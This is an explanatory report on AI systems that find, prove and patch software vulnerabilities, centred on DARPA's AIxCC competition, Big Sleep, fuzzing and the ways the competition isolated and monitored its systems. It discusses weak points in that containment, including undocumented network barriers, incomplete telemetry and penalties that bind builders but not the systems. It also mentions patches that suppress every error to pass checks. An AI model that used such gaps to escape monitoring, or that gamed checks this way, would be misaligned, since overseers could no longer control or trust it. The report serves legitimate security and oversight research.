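# AI systems that find and patch software vulnerabilities in isolated environments

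## Software vulnerabilities and the systems that search for them

A software vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to make a program do something its owner did not intend. For most of computing history, people found these flaws by reading code and running automated tests, and others wrote the repairs. Since 2023, several research groups and companies have handed more of this work to AI systems. These systems search source code for vulnerabilities, produce evidence that a flaw is real and often write the repair, with no person involved while they run.

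The best-documented systems are Big Sleep, an agent that Google built for its own security research, and the seven finalists of the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a competition that DARPA, the US military's research agency, held from 2023 to 2025. General-purpose language models now do much of the same work with far less supporting software.

### One flaw, from bug to patch

Take a photo-sharing website that displays the caption stored inside each uploaded image. In the image file, two bytes give the length of the caption, and the text comes next. The program reads the number and copies that many bytes into the web page:

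```
n = read_two_bytes(file)         // stated length of the caption
copy(page, caption_start, n)     // copies n bytes, whatever the file holds
```

This works with an ordinary file. But an attacker can upload a file that gives the length as 4,000 and contains only the five letters of "beach". The program copies the five letters and then the next 3,995 bytes of its own memory, which may include another user's password. The missing check is a bug, meaning a programming mistake. It is also a vulnerability, because a stranger controls the file and can gain something by giving a false length. If the program read only files it had written itself, the missing check would probably be only a bug.

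MITRE, a non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of software weaknesses, lists this mistake as number 130. The best-known example in MITRE's *CWE-130* is Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library that let outsiders read server memory, possibly including private cryptographic keys. Heartbleed was present in many of the world's computers for nearly two and a half years before anyone reported it in spring 2014, and DARPA (2016) estimated that it had exposed about half a million secure servers.

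A vulnerability is a zero-day until the program's maintainers learn of it, even if others already know about it. *A summer of security* (Walker, 2025) describes a flaw in the SQLite database engine that only "threat actors" knew about until Google's agent found it. The distinction also matters for judging AI systems, because finding a flaw that an examiner planted is a different test from finding one that nobody on the defending side has seen. The AIxCC (2025) scoring guide distinguishes between the two.

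The caption bug may not crash the program. An operating system stops a program only when it touches memory that the system has not given it, and the few thousand bytes past the end of a caption often belong to the program too, so the site keeps running and leaks data. Testers therefore use a sanitizer, a checking tool built into a test version of the program, which reports errors such as illegal memory access. AddressSanitizer, the usual one for the C language, surrounds each block of memory with a forbidden zone and halts the program as soon as it touches one. The documentation for LLVM's *libFuzzer*, a widely used testing library, recommends sanitizers because they turn silent misbehaviour into an error at the moment it happens.

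Running the whole website for every test would be slow, so testers can use a harness, a small program that feeds chosen input into one part of a larger program. Here, the harness would pass a block of bytes directly to the caption reader, skipping the upload form and login. Fuzzing means running the harness on huge numbers of mutated inputs to see which ones make it fail. Starting from a normal image with a caption length of 5, a fuzzer can change the length to 1,029 by flipping a single bit in the upper length byte, and the sanitizer halts the program at once.

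The name "fuzzing" goes back to Barton Miller, who around 1990 noticed Unix programs crashing when he sent them commands remotely during a thunderstorm. According to Google's *Fuzz testing*, he and his students later found inputs that crashed over a quarter of the common Unix utilities they examined. Today's fuzzers record which code each input reaches and use this to guide their search, keeping inputs that reach new code and mutating them further.

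A harness, a fuzzer and a sanitizer together are enough to find Heartbleed. Google's tutorial *Finding Heartbleed* walks through the process, which ends with a report of an illegal read from the heap, the pool from which programs take memory as they need it. *How Heartbleed could've been found* (hboeck, 2015) describes rediscovering the flaw a year after it became public, with a fairly simple setup that used no knowledge of the bug's details. However, hboeck already knew that OpenSSL had been worth searching.

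A fuzzer can also find flaws only in code that its harness reaches. When Google's agent found its first SQLite flaw, Project Zero, the company's team for hunting zero-days, concluded that earlier fuzzing had missed it largely because the harnesses left out the affected code or contained an older version of it. But when the team then fuzzed a build that did include the code, it still found nothing after 150 CPU-hours.

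A proof of vulnerability (PoV) is an input that reproducibly crashes the program when run through its harness. For the photo site, the doctored image is the PoV. The term comes from DARPA's competitions, and AIxCC used it in this narrow sense. According to the documentation of AIxCC's submission interface, a system submitted a data file and named the harness and sanitizer to run it with. The organisers' machines then ran the file again. *AIxCC recap* (lkmidas, 2025), a competitor's account, confirms that any input that triggered a crash, including a sanitizer error, counted.

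An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability to gain something for an attacker. For the photo site, it might be a script that uploads thousands of doctored images and searches the returned captions for passwords. If a flaw lets an attacker write past the end of a block of memory, an exploit can sometimes take control of the machine. This usually takes much more work than causing a crash, because the attacker has to arrange what lies next in memory and get past defences that the harness leaves out. A PoV does neither, and it may concern code that no outsider can reach in the finished product.

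The patch for the caption reader is a one-line check that the stated length does not exceed the bytes remaining in the file. Judging a patch is harder than writing this one. Trail of Bits' *Buckle up, Buttercup, AIxCC's scored round is underway* (2025), by a finalist team, says that under the competition's standard a patch must address the root cause and must not break the program's functional tests. Re-running the PoV shows only whether the crash is gone. A patch that made the program refuse every image with a caption would pass that check but fail the functional tests. Subtler bad patches can pass both. Team Atlanta, another finalist, warned of "patches" that wrap a Java program's entry point in code that suppresses every error. For that reason, the team called a patch that passed its checks only "likely correct".

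### From the Cyber Grand Challenge to Big Sleep

Fully automatic systems for this work predate language models. DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge (2014–2016) began with over 100 teams. Seven reached the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, each represented by a cyber reasoning system (CRS), which finds, proves and repairs vulnerabilities without human help. According to DARPA's *CGC*, the systems had to protect their own hosts and keep the software on them working while looking for weaknesses in their opponents. The software was custom-made and came as binaries (compiled machine code) without the source. Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the event, records 96 rounds in a little over nine hours.

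Because the systems attacked one another, a PoV had to show more than a crash. DARPA's *Understanding Proofs of Vulnerability in CFE* allowed two kinds. The first made the target fail at an instruction address agreed with the referee software, with an agreed value in one other register, which demonstrates control over what the processor does next. The second read secret memory, which DARPA's *Submitting a Challenge Binary* specifies as four consecutive bytes from a page of random data. The photo-site bug would qualify only if the over-read reached that page. Czarnecki describes a similar program from the contest, an image toolkit with an out-of-bounds read that could leak the secret page, and rates the flaw medium to discover and easy to prove and to fix. A PoV in 2016 was therefore much closer to a working exploit than one in 2025, so counts of PoVs from the two competitions are not directly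 comparable.

Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize and an invitation to the human hacking contest at the DEF CON conference that same week. It finished last of the fifteen teams there, with 72,047 points to the winners' 113,555, but was only about 1,300 points behind the next team. According to lecture slides from ISSISP (2017), a security summer school, some of the automated systems found and patched a version of Heartbleed rebuilt for the contest in under five minutes, but the systems missed many other vulnerabilities and human teams beat them easily.

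Like the 2016 competition, AIxCC required systems to work fully autonomously, but they no longer attacked one another. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a systematic study of AIxCC, calls it a spiritual successor to the earlier competition and sets out the differences. The targets were real open-source projects in C and Java, with the source code supplied. Organisers planted most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on historical ones, so that a language model could not simply recall the answer from its training data. The competing systems could use commercial language models, which did not exist in usable form in 2016. A patch earned up to three times as many points as a proof of vulnerability (PoV).

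Java also widened the range of flaws. The language checks memory bounds itself, so its typical vulnerabilities are of other kinds, such as path traversal, where a crafted file name gives access to files outside the permitted folder, or command injection, where the machine runs part of the input as a command. AddressSanitizer monitors memory, so detecting these flaws requires a different kind of sanitizer that checks for dangerous operations.

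In August 2023, Google's OSS-Fuzz team, which runs a free fuzzing service for open-source projects, announced that it was using language models to write harnesses. Google (2024) reported that the results included a vulnerability in OpenSSL. The fuzzer still does the searching, and the harnesses written by the model let it test more code.

In mid-2023, Project Zero began developing Naptime, a scaffold that lets a language model work like a vulnerability researcher by reading code, running the target program and testing its guesses (Glazunov and Brand, 2024). A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, splits up its work and checks its output. Project Zero tested Naptime on CyberSecEval 2, a set of small synthetic programs from Meta. In one group of tests, the model had to exploit an overflow to make a program print a score that normal execution cannot produce. GPT-4 Turbo,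 a leading model at the time, had scored 0.05 out of 1 in Meta's original setup, where it saw the code and had to answer without any visible reasoning. With Naptime's tools, it scored 0.71 on a single attempt.

Another group of tests required only a crash. Glazunov and Brand found that many of the programs contained an assertion, a line that deliberately stops the program when a condition fails, which the model could trigger with any odd character. This counted as success even though the model had not reached the intended flaw. After the researchers removed the assertion, GPT-4 Turbo's best score over twenty attempts fell from 0.76 to 0.55. The problem is relevant to PoVs generally, because a crash proves that something failed but is much weaker evidence that the failure matters. Glazunov and Brand also acknowledged that these were toy problems, in which a bug always exists and the way to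 reach it is known, whereas much of real security research consists of finding the right place to look.

Naptime became Big Sleep when Google DeepMind joined the project. Big Sleep's developers chose SQLite as a target because an AIxCC team had found a less serious bug there during the August 2024 semifinal.

### Three settings, and what "isolated" means in each

All this work happens in isolated environments, which are machines that restrict a system's network access, credentials and human contact. The restrictions serve different purposes, and it is easy to mistakenly assume that one environment is as safe as another.

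DARPA competitions isolate the competing systems largely to keep their builders from intervening. Zhang and colleagues report that teams in the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) could not touch their systems during a round, and that each system ran in a closed network with a few permitted connections, including to the language models it needed. These restrictions ensure that scores reflect only what the systems did on their own. The Cyber Grand Challenge was stricter and used an air-gapped network, which had no outside connections, so systems built to attack one another could not attack anything outside the competition.

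When an agent runs in a company's research infrastructure, its operators work there too. For the SQLite experiment, Big Sleep's developers picked the code changes for the agent to study, adjusted its instructions, and later reported the flaw to the maintainers. Glazunov and Brand describe Naptime's Python tool, which the model uses to run its own scripts, as sandboxed. This kind of sandbox limits what code can access but doesn't separate the agent from its operators.

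An evaluation range is an environment where researchers ask a model to carry out attacks. Some exercises are sets of separate puzzles. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), for example, tests language models on 40 tasks from professional hacking contests. Others use a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for practising or measuring attacks. The isolation has to stop a working attack from reaching other people's machines. If it fails, outsiders are harmed, whereas a leak in a competition network might only spoil the result. Containing seven repair systems for the length of a contest also does not show that a network can contain a model instructed to break into systems.

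AI developers have published safety frameworks with cyber thresholds, which are levels of cyber capability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. These thresholds are about attacks, but much of the public evidence about systems that find and patch vulnerabilities consists of PoVs and patches. How close do these systems come to the thresholds? And apart from keeping a system's builders out, how far does the isolation constrain the system itself?

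## How the DARPA competition isolated its systems

In the AIxCC final, DARPA kept people almost completely away from the competing systems but left the systems several connections to the outside world. It had allowed far fewer in the semifinal a year earlier.

### A scored round from start to finish

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) required each team's cyber reasoning system to be running in an account on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, by 26 June 2025, when the scored round of the final opened. DARPA supplied and paid for a separate account for each round. Teams had another account for development, with $100,000 to spend.

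Each team described its setup in a script for Terraform, a tool that creates cloud machines and networks from text files. One command had to start the whole system, ready for work. The running version had to match a labelled release in a private code repository that DARPA provided, which let the organisers see which code had competed and rebuild it later to check the results.

When the round opened, DARPA revoked every team's access to its account. The CRS then received tasks through an interface that its team had built to DARPA's specification, and sent its results to a second interface, which the organisers ran. Each task consisted of source code, a deadline and a standard set of tools for building and testing the program. Several tasks could arrive at once. The CRS submitted PoVs and patches, and it also had to judge vulnerability reports that the organisers sent out during the round,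 some of which were false. The organisers' server gave each submission a tracking number, which the CRS could use to find out whether the submission had passed the automatic checks. The server rejected late submissions. According to Zhang and colleagues, the round lasted about 143 hours, with six hours allowed for a task about a single code change and twelve for a whole codebase.

The organisers and the teams could still talk while the systems ran. If a problem arose that the organisers could not settle, DARPA could put it to the teams on the chat service Slack, give them 24 hours to consider it and have the team leaders vote. People could therefore influence the round, but no team could access its own system to repair it.

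After scoring, each team received a record of its system's exchanges with the organisers' server and the logs the organisers had collected. Teams got their Azure accounts back within seven days of the end of the round. DARPA said it held the accounts back to encourage teams to use the logs.

Nobody could log in during the round, so any mistake in the system at the start stayed there. Team Atlanta's *Atlantis Infrastructure* describes how the winning team narrowly avoided this. The rules barred patches from changing a harness, so the team's patching component was programmed not to modify any file with "fuzz" in its path. A few hours before the final submission, a last test against the organisers' interface showed that every challenge sat in a directory whose name began with "ossfuzz", which meant the component could not write any patches. The team fixed the bug within an hour. If the round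 had already started, the system would probably have run for six days without producing a patch.

Zhang and colleagues found no sign of activity from two of the strongest systems after the third and fourth of the round's seven phases, and the teams that built them had no access to restart them. DARPA had held three unscored rounds between April and June to try to catch such failures early, and teams had no access to their systems during those rounds either.

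### What the systems could reach

While the round ran, DARPA restricted each CRS to a network allowlist, meaning a list of outside addresses that an isolated system may contact, with all others blocked or forbidden. DARPA described the list by type of resource and did not publish individual addresses:

- the competition interface, over a virtual private network (an encrypted link between two private networks)
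- commercial language models that the organisers had approved
- whatever a system needed to build and run the harnesses in the challenges

Teams could not rent extra computers elsewhere or call non-public services unless the organisers had approved them. The list does not mention the server that collected the systems' logs, although every CRS had to send data to it. DARPA presumably counted it as part of the competition's own infrastructure.

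The commercial models ran on their providers' machines, outside the isolated network. To analyse a function or draft a patch, a CRS typically sent source code, crash reports and instructions to a provider and received the model's answer, repeating this throughout the round. The logs that Zhang and colleagues examined show calls to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Every finalist relied on outside models for some of its reasoning, but how much depended on the system's design. The team 42-b3yond-6ug used language models only for supporting jobs when searching for bugs and left the rest to fuzzing and program analysis, whereas Theori built its system around agents that worked as independently as possible.

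Sending code to a model provider matters little in a contest on open-source software. But a company that used such a system on unreleased software would give the provider parts of that software, however well it had isolated its own machines. When a CRS used a commercial model to help repair a real zero-day, the provider would have received a description of the flaw before the program's maintainers did.

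Where a cyber reasoning system (CRS) made its decisions also matters for judging the isolation. The organisers could limit which addresses a CRS contacted, but the part that decided what to do next often ran on third-party servers. The organisers could observe only that part's inputs and outputs.

The competition made the allowance for building harnesses because real open-source projects rarely contain everything they need, and their build scripts fetch libraries and tools from elsewhere. For example, Zhang and colleagues report that the challenges based on PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, downloaded their own copy of the fuzzer Jazzer and so bypassed the version that teams had installed.

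Such an allowance is hard to keep narrow, because a site that serves the one library a build needs usually serves many other files too. One of those files could be the original version of the challenge project, and comparing it with the organisers' version would reveal the lines they had changed, including the planted flaws. DARPA made a rule against this, telling teams that they would probably be disqualified if their systems compared the challenge code with another copy of it or looked for the organisers' writing habits in the code. It needed the rule even without the allowance, since a team could have packed copies of popular projects into its CRS beforehand.

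### Money and telemetry

Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on commercial models in the scored round, according to Zhang and colleagues. DARPA issued the access keys for the models, and the model providers limited how many requests a system could send. A team could divide the work among as many machines as its budget allowed.

If a system overspent either of its budgets, the organisers would not score anything it submitted afterwards. Nothing in the guide indicates that they would also have switched the system off. The penalty gave teams a strong reason to stay within their budgets, but it was not a hard cap on the resources a system could use.

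Team Atlanta added stricter spending controls of its own. Its system set aside a share of the cloud and model budgets for each challenge as it arrived. The team also ran its own copy of LiteLLM, an open-source program that forwards requests to different model providers and tracks the cost. Each component had its own key with a spending limit, so a component that went wrong on one challenge could not use up the money for other challenges. Neither budget ran out, although Team Atlanta spent more than any other team.

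DARPA also required each CRS to send telemetry, or reports on its own activity, while it ran. For every call to a language model, whether commercial or the team's own, the CRS had to report the input, output, duration and other details in the format of OpenTelemetry, a common standard for such records. DARPA encouraged teams to send their other logs but did not require it.

The same data was used to calculate each team's spending on models, so the calculation depended on the systems' own reports. DARPA owned the keys, so it could presumably have checked the reports against the providers' bills, though it did not mention this in the guide.

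The telemetry had large gaps. Even with the organisers' full database, Zhang and colleagues usually could not work out why a CRS had succeeded or failed on a particular vulnerability. Teams had uploaded only some of their logs to avoid slowing their systems down, and they did not have to ensure that records from many machines working in parallel were in the right order. The researchers therefore treat the recorded model use as a lower bound. AIxCC had built its telemetry mainly for live monitoring and scoring, so they recommend that future competitions design theirs for later analysis from the start.

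The same gaps would hinder a safety audit. An incomplete record can show that a system contacted a forbidden address, but it is much weaker evidence that a system never did.

### Technical limits, rules and audits

Some of the limits were clearly enforced by technical means. DARPA withdrew the teams' permissions on their Azure accounts, so the ban on human help did not depend on trust. The organisers' server rejected late submissions, and using the commercial models at DARPA's expense required the right keys.

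The internet limits are harder to classify as a barrier or a rule. DARPA wrote that a CRS "will have restricted access to the internet", which suggests a barrier, and that teams "may not use" outside computers without approval, which suggests a rule. DARPA did not explain in the guide what would have happened if a CRS had tried to contact an address that was not on the list. Zhang and colleagues draw each CRS inside an isolated network but do not describe a firewall or filter. The teams wrote their own network setups in Terraform, and the published documents do not show whether DARPA, which supplied the accounts, added a filter on top of these or relied on the teams to comply.

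DARPA backed the technical limits with the threat of disqualification. Under the heading "No Phoning Home", it classed any attempt to get around the network restrictions as malicious, and it said it would disqualify teams for tampering with the competition's infrastructure before or during the event. It also announced "various sensors" and records for auditors, but didn't say what the sensors would measure. The binding list of offences is in DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024), and the guide's list was only informative. The rules cover flooding a competitor's network with traffic, manipulating the scoring infrastructure and attacking the organisers' property. A team whose CRS had any mission besides finding and fixing vulnerabilities in the challenges needed written clearance first.

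DARPA also controlled custom models mainly through rules. Teams could train a model in advance, but it had to run on Azure during the round. DARPA had to approve the model at least seven days before the round opened, and the team had to publish its weights (the numbers learned in training that determine the model's behaviour). Teams could keep their training data private, but they had to give the organisers access so that they could reproduce the training. DARPA banned models that worked as lookup tables from known projects to known flaws, and warned that it could disqualify teams for disguising how a model worked.

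Team Atlanta was the only finalist to use a custom model, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama that it ran inside its own cluster to help with patches. According to Zhang and colleagues, interest in custom models was low because writing better instructions for a leading commercial model was cheaper and more predictable than training a model.

All these penalties apply to teams. A team that cheated risked its reputation and its prize money, which was $4 million for first place in the final, but a CRS has neither to lose. DARPA's wording also doesn't distinguish between an escape route that a builder planned and one that a system devised by itself while working on a task. This was reasonable for a contest in which the obvious worry was cheating by the builders, but the threat of disqualification does little to constrain the system itself. The remaining constraints are the technical barrier,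 which DARPA did not document, and monitoring with incomplete logs.

### The tighter semifinal

DARPA ran the systems itself for the semifinal in August 2024. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024), teams had to submit their code by 15 July, more than three weeks before the event. The organisers then converted each team's configuration automatically and installed the system on a dedicated cluster of three machines, each with 64 virtual processors and 256 GB of memory. Teams could not add machines. The systems had no internet access during the competition, so each team's repository had to contain every component its system needed. DARPA advised teams to practise with their systems disconnected from the internet.

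The systems still used commercial models. In the semifinal, the organisers ran a proxy server that passed each request on to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Microsoft's Azure. Through the proxy, they could observe and, if necessary, block all traffic to the models. In the final, they instead issued keys and collected the systems' own reports. The semifinal arrangement is better documented as a technical barrier, although source code and crash reports left the competition network with every request.

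DARPA also banned custom models from the semifinal and limited teams to model versions it named in advance. It wanted to see what general-purpose commercial models could do for this kind of work and to make sure every team had access to shared computing resources.

DARPA gave other reasons for the lack of internet access. It wanted a reliable and fair competition, and a smaller "attack surface", which is the set of points at which someone could try to break into a system. DARPA did not specify whether the attackers it had in mind were outsiders, rival teams or the competing systems themselves. Reliability and fairness have little to do with what a CRS might do to the outside world.

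The organisers loosened the sandbox partly because they had fewer teams to manage. Forty-two teams took part in the semifinal and seven reached the final, so the organisers could let each finalist deploy its own system on Azure, Zhang and colleagues explain. A change of build tools may have been another reason. Preparing each semifinal project had taken a lot of engineering work, so for the final the organisers adopted the ready-made build tools of Google's OSS-Fuzz. Builds that download their own tools would have failed without internet access unless someone had collected all the files beforehand. Zhang and colleagues do not make this connection themselves, but it would explain why build resources appear on the final's allowlist.

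Loosening the sandbox gave teams more room to scale up and choose their own tools, but the organisers lost their single point of control over model traffic. The decision does not appear to have been based on evidence that the systems were safe to connect.

The table below compares the two events. "Closed" means no access during the round, "restricted" means access within set limits, and "open" would mean access without limits.

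| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 | Enforcement in the final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human contact with the system | Closed: organisers installed and ran it | Closed: no team access from the opening until after the round | Technical: loss of account permissions |
| Internet | Closed, apart from model requests through the organisers' proxy | Restricted: competition interface, approved models, build resources | Rule and audit; technical method not published |
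| Computing | Restricted: three fixed machines per team | Restricted: $85,000 of Azure services per team | Scoring rule: no points for submissions after overspending |
| Model access | Restricted: named commercial models only, no custom models | Restricted: $50,000 of approved commercial models, plus custom models with prior approval | Organisers' keys, telemetry, scoring rule and prior approval |

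## How a competition system finds, proves and patches a vulnerability

Each cyber reasoning system (CRS) ran in a closed Azure account and had only hours to find a flaw, prove it and repair the code. All seven finalists combined fuzzers with language models, but they disagreed about how much to rely on the models. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), which draws on interviews with every team, describes differences over whether AI should replace or supplement traditional security tools and how much risk to take with submissions.

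Most of what outsiders know about how the seven systems compare comes from a study by Zhang and colleagues, who read the code that each team submitted and had access to the organisers' database. They are not neutral, since they include members of three finalist teams (Team Atlanta, Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse) and staff of Kudu Dynamics, which organised the competition, and a gift from Team Atlanta helped pay for the research. They sent their descriptions of the systems to all seven teams, and three confirmed them. Anyone can check the designs, because all the teams have published their code, but the study's explanations of why one system did better than another deserve more caution.

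The organisers planted 63 vulnerabilities, 33 of them in tasks that covered a whole codebase and 30 in tasks about a single code change. The code changes that contained a planted flaw were 163 to 1,407 lines long, while the largest codebase, the network analyser Wireshark, has 4.9 million lines. The change did not always contain the flaw. Kim, Min and colleagues (2026) point out in *PatchIsland* that a change might only switch on a feature that exposes an older flaw elsewhere.

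### Fuzzing with model-written inputs

A fuzzer needs sensible starting inputs, because mutating random bytes rarely produces anything that passes a program's first checks. On its own, it also gets stuck at conditions that random changes almost never satisfy, such as a comparison with a specific eight-byte value. Most of the finalists used language models to help with both problems.

A CRS began by building the program with a sanitizer and starting many copies of the fuzzer at once. In every system except FuzzingBrain, the copies shared inputs that reached new code. Five teams had collected starting inputs, known as seeds, from public sources before the competition. Their systems matched these seeds to harnesses by comparing names and file formats, or by checking which seeds reached the most code.

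Next, a language model read the harness, worked out what kind of input it expected and wrote more seeds. Six of the seven systems used models to write seeds. The model usually wrote a short Python script that produced the input. A script can calculate lengths and checksums that a model might get wrong if it wrote the bytes itself. For the photo site described earlier, the script could assemble a valid image and fill in the caption length, which would give the fuzzer a working file to mutate.

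The fuzzers then ran while the system tracked which code they reached. Atlantis, Buttercup, RoboDuck and Artiphishell also looked for places where the fuzzers had stopped making progress, gave the model the surrounding code, and asked it for inputs that would get past them. The fuzzers mutated these inputs like any other seeds.

Some teams changed how their fuzzers worked. In Atlantis, RoboDuck and Artiphishell, models wrote descriptions of whole input formats that software could use to generate or decode inputs. In Artiphishell, a model also annotated the program's code to mark certain internal values as signs of progress, so the fuzzer could keep an input that changed one of those values even if it reached no new code. Atlantis and BugBuster could steer their fuzzers towards chosen parts of a program. Only Atlantis used concolic execution, which follows a running program, records the condition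 at each branch as an equation about the input, and solves the equations to find an input that takes a different branch.

When an input crashed the program, the system compared the crash with earlier ones, usually by looking at which functions were running at the time. It immediately submitted anything that looked new. Zhang and colleagues explain that the scoring rules encouraged this, because a correct PoV that duplicated an earlier one did not reduce a team's accuracy.

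### Model-led search

The other pipeline starts with a suspicion about a particular piece of code. Five systems first listed suspect places. A model read the source code and suggested some of them. Atlantis, RoboDuck and Artiphishell got more from static analysers, which examine code without running it. Atlantis also used a list of "sinks", operations such as running a command that are dangerous if an attacker controls their input.

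Such lists contain many false alarms, and testing each one takes time and money, so the systems filtered them. Artiphishell combined weighted votes from several tools, and Lacrosse did the same with several models. Atlantis checked whether the harness could reach the suspect code. RoboDuck used the probabilities that a language model assigns to its possible next words. When the model classifies a suspected vulnerability as real or false, the probability it gives to each answer is a rough measure of confidence and requires only a word or so of output.

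An agent then tried to write an input that triggered the flaw. Depending on the system, it could see the chain of function calls leading to the suspect code, the program's logs and the code that earlier attempts had reached. It could sometimes also pause the program in a debugger to inspect its memory. Four teams gave the agent advice specific to the type of flaw. The agent ran its input, read the result and tried again.

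Atlantis, RoboDuck and Artiphishell split this job between two agents. One looked for an input that reached the suspect code, and the other changed that input until the code failed. For the photo site, the first agent would need to find a valid image that makes the program read a caption, and the second would only have to falsify the length. Zhang and colleagues call the second an "exploit agent", although it only had to cause a crash and did not have to gain anything from it.

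Two systems used only part of this pipeline. Buttercup had no list of suspects, and its agent chose where to look while writing inputs. Lacrosse made a list but passed the suspects directly to its patching component without trying to write PoVs for them.

The two pipelines also exchanged results. In five systems, the fuzzers received the inputs that the agents had written, including the ones that failed. An agent might write a correctly formatted file that reaches the right function but contains a slightly wrong number, and a fuzzer can quickly try thousands of other numbers. In Atlantis, RoboDuck and Artiphishell, the agents also received information about which code the fuzzers had reached. If a fuzzer's input reached a suspect line without crashing the program, an agent could continue working from that input.

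### A planted flaw in curl

One of the flaws that Zhang and colleagues discuss was in curl, a widely used program for transferring data over networks. The organisers based five tasks on curl. According to daniel.haxx.se's *AIxCC curl details* (2025), they wrote an entire new protocol handler for one of them.

The flaw was a backdoor in a code change, marked with a "flag" string like those in hacking contests. Triggering it made curl use a pointer that held address zero, where there is no valid memory, and crash. Plain fuzzing did not find the flaw in the study's tests. The curl harness expects a file of records, each with a type, a length and a value. If a random mutation changes a length, the harness may misread everything that follows.

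The path to the flaw was also hard to see in the source code because it went through an indirect call, which uses a variable holding the address of the function to run instead of the function's name. The reader has to work out from other parts of the program which function that will be.

For this flaw, the usual model-led workflow would start with a model reading the code change and marking the backdoor as suspicious. An agent would then trace the calls from the harness to that code and work out which function the variable refers to. It would learn the record format from the harness and write a Python script that produces a valid file containing the triggering data. The system would run the harness on the file, and if the sanitizer reported the bad memory access, it would submit the file as a PoV. If the program didn't crash, the agent would revise the script, and the fuzzers could use the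 failed file as a seed.

The patching component then receives the PoV, the sanitizer's report and the source code. In this case it only has to delete the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues class this as a simple repair that an ordinary coding agent can make.

At least one of the finalists found this flaw, which is good evidence that their systems could construct an input to target a given place in unfamiliar code. It is weaker evidence that they could find the place themselves, because the code change narrowed the search and the flaw came with a "flag" string, which real vulnerabilities don't have.

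### Seven designs

Team Atlanta built Atlantis, the winning system, on the principle that any technique is worth including if it finds something the others miss. Several bug-finding modules worked independently and shared their inputs. Eight patching agents followed different approaches. The team built six of them and added two existing coding agents, Aider and SWE-agent. If one method failed on a task, another could still succeed.

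Trail of Bits engineers designed Buttercup, which finished second, to work in fixed steps based on their own experience. They used language models only where traditional tools fell short, and avoided the most powerful reasoning models because they believed a mid-tier model could handle a small, well-defined problem. Buttercup's model use still cost about $21,100, the second-highest amount in the final and more than its cloud computing cost.

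Theori's RoboDuck, which finished third, worked from a list of suspected bugs. The system filtered each one, tried to prove it, wrote a patch for it and compared it with the organisers' vulnerability reports. The agents had a lot of freedom to choose their next step. For example, the agent that wrote patches could send another agent questions about the code.

The other four teams made quite different choices:

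- FuzzingBrain had a simple structure with 23 separate strategies for prompting models, each in its own Python script. The team used AI to write over 90% of the code.
- Artiphishell, by the team Shellphish, had the widest range of techniques. It consisted of 53 components, and the team had to build its own platform to coordinate them.
- BugBuster, by 42-b3yond-6ug, relied on fuzzing and program analysis to find bugs. Its patching agent tried 16 combinations of settings and background information.
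- Lacrosse distributed its tasks with a program written in Lisp, an older programming language. It ran several models in parallel or as backups for one another, and when patching it moved from cheaper models to more expensive ones.

All seven systems used OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude. The patching components of every system except Buttercup and Artiphishell could also use Google's Gemini. Together, the teams spent about $79,000 on models, including about $55,000 on Anthropic's. Theori was the main exception, spending more than twice as much on GPT as on Claude. All of these models were available by June 2025, so they are now several generations old.

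The final did not show which design was best. The winner had the most varied system, but it also kept running throughout while some competitors failed. Zhang and colleagues did not test the systems with individual techniques removed, because that would have required moving all seven to a common platform. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, have started to build one. They report that the published systems are largely unusable outside their original teams, because each depends on competition infrastructure that no longer exists. After moving Atlantis to their platform, they found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them high-severity, in eight open-source projects.

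### Compared with plain fuzzing

To estimate how much the systems added to existing methods, Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers on the same challenges. The fuzzers worked in parallel and shared inputs but had no help from language models. The researchers repeated the experiment three times and counted every flaw the fuzzers found in at least one run.

Fuzzing alone found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The seven systems together found 22 of the remaining 29, eight in C and fourteen in Java. Neither the fuzzers nor the systems found the last seven.

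The organisers put easy flaws into some projects, including the network proxy shadowsocks-libev, to test patching and the sorting of duplicates there, so the 34 is not a reliable estimate of how much fuzzing finds in real software. The 22 is a combined total for seven well-funded systems, so comparing it with a single fuzzing setup favours those systems. The researchers acknowledge that longer runs, a different fuzzer or better seeds might have found more.

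They nevertheless attribute most of the difference to language models. Only a few teams improved their fuzzers without using a model, but most of the systems found flaws that the plain fuzzers missed. FuzzingBrain provides the clearest evidence. Apart from running ordinary fuzzers in parallel, it relied entirely on models to write its inputs, and it found several of these flaws.

Fifteen of the 22 were in tasks about a code change, where the system had at most a few thousand lines to examine before it started writing inputs. The other seven came from whole codebases. The models' advantage was therefore clearest when someone had already narrowed down where to look. Glazunov and Brand had found that this part of security research was missing from the tests they used for Naptime.

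Many of the 22 involved obstacles that are hard to get past by random mutation but easy to describe in code. Some required a valid PDF with an embedded form, or a spreadsheet with particular contents. In others, the program decoded or decompressed the input before reaching the flaw. Changing one byte of a compressed file usually makes it unreadable, so a fuzzer makes little progress, but a model can write a script that creates the dangerous data and then compresses it. The systems also dealt with text patterns, file links that disguised a path, and mathematical conditions that an input had to meet. Several flaws lay behind indirect calls like the one in curl.

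Every system failed on two other curl flaws because the input had to pass through cryptographic calculations such as AES encryption, a standard method of scrambling data with a key. An ordinary program does these calculations exactly, but the models kept making up wrong intermediate values. Zhang and colleagues suggest having a tool check the models' work.

The systems also did badly when several similar flaws shared one harness. A harness for PDFBox, the Java library for PDF files, could reach six planted flaws, four that made the program time out and two that used up its memory. A timeout leaves few clues about its cause, so the systems had trouble telling these flaws apart. The program also kept getting stuck on the easiest flaw before it could reach the deeper ones. A system could have repaired that flaw and continued searching in the repaired program, but none tried this.

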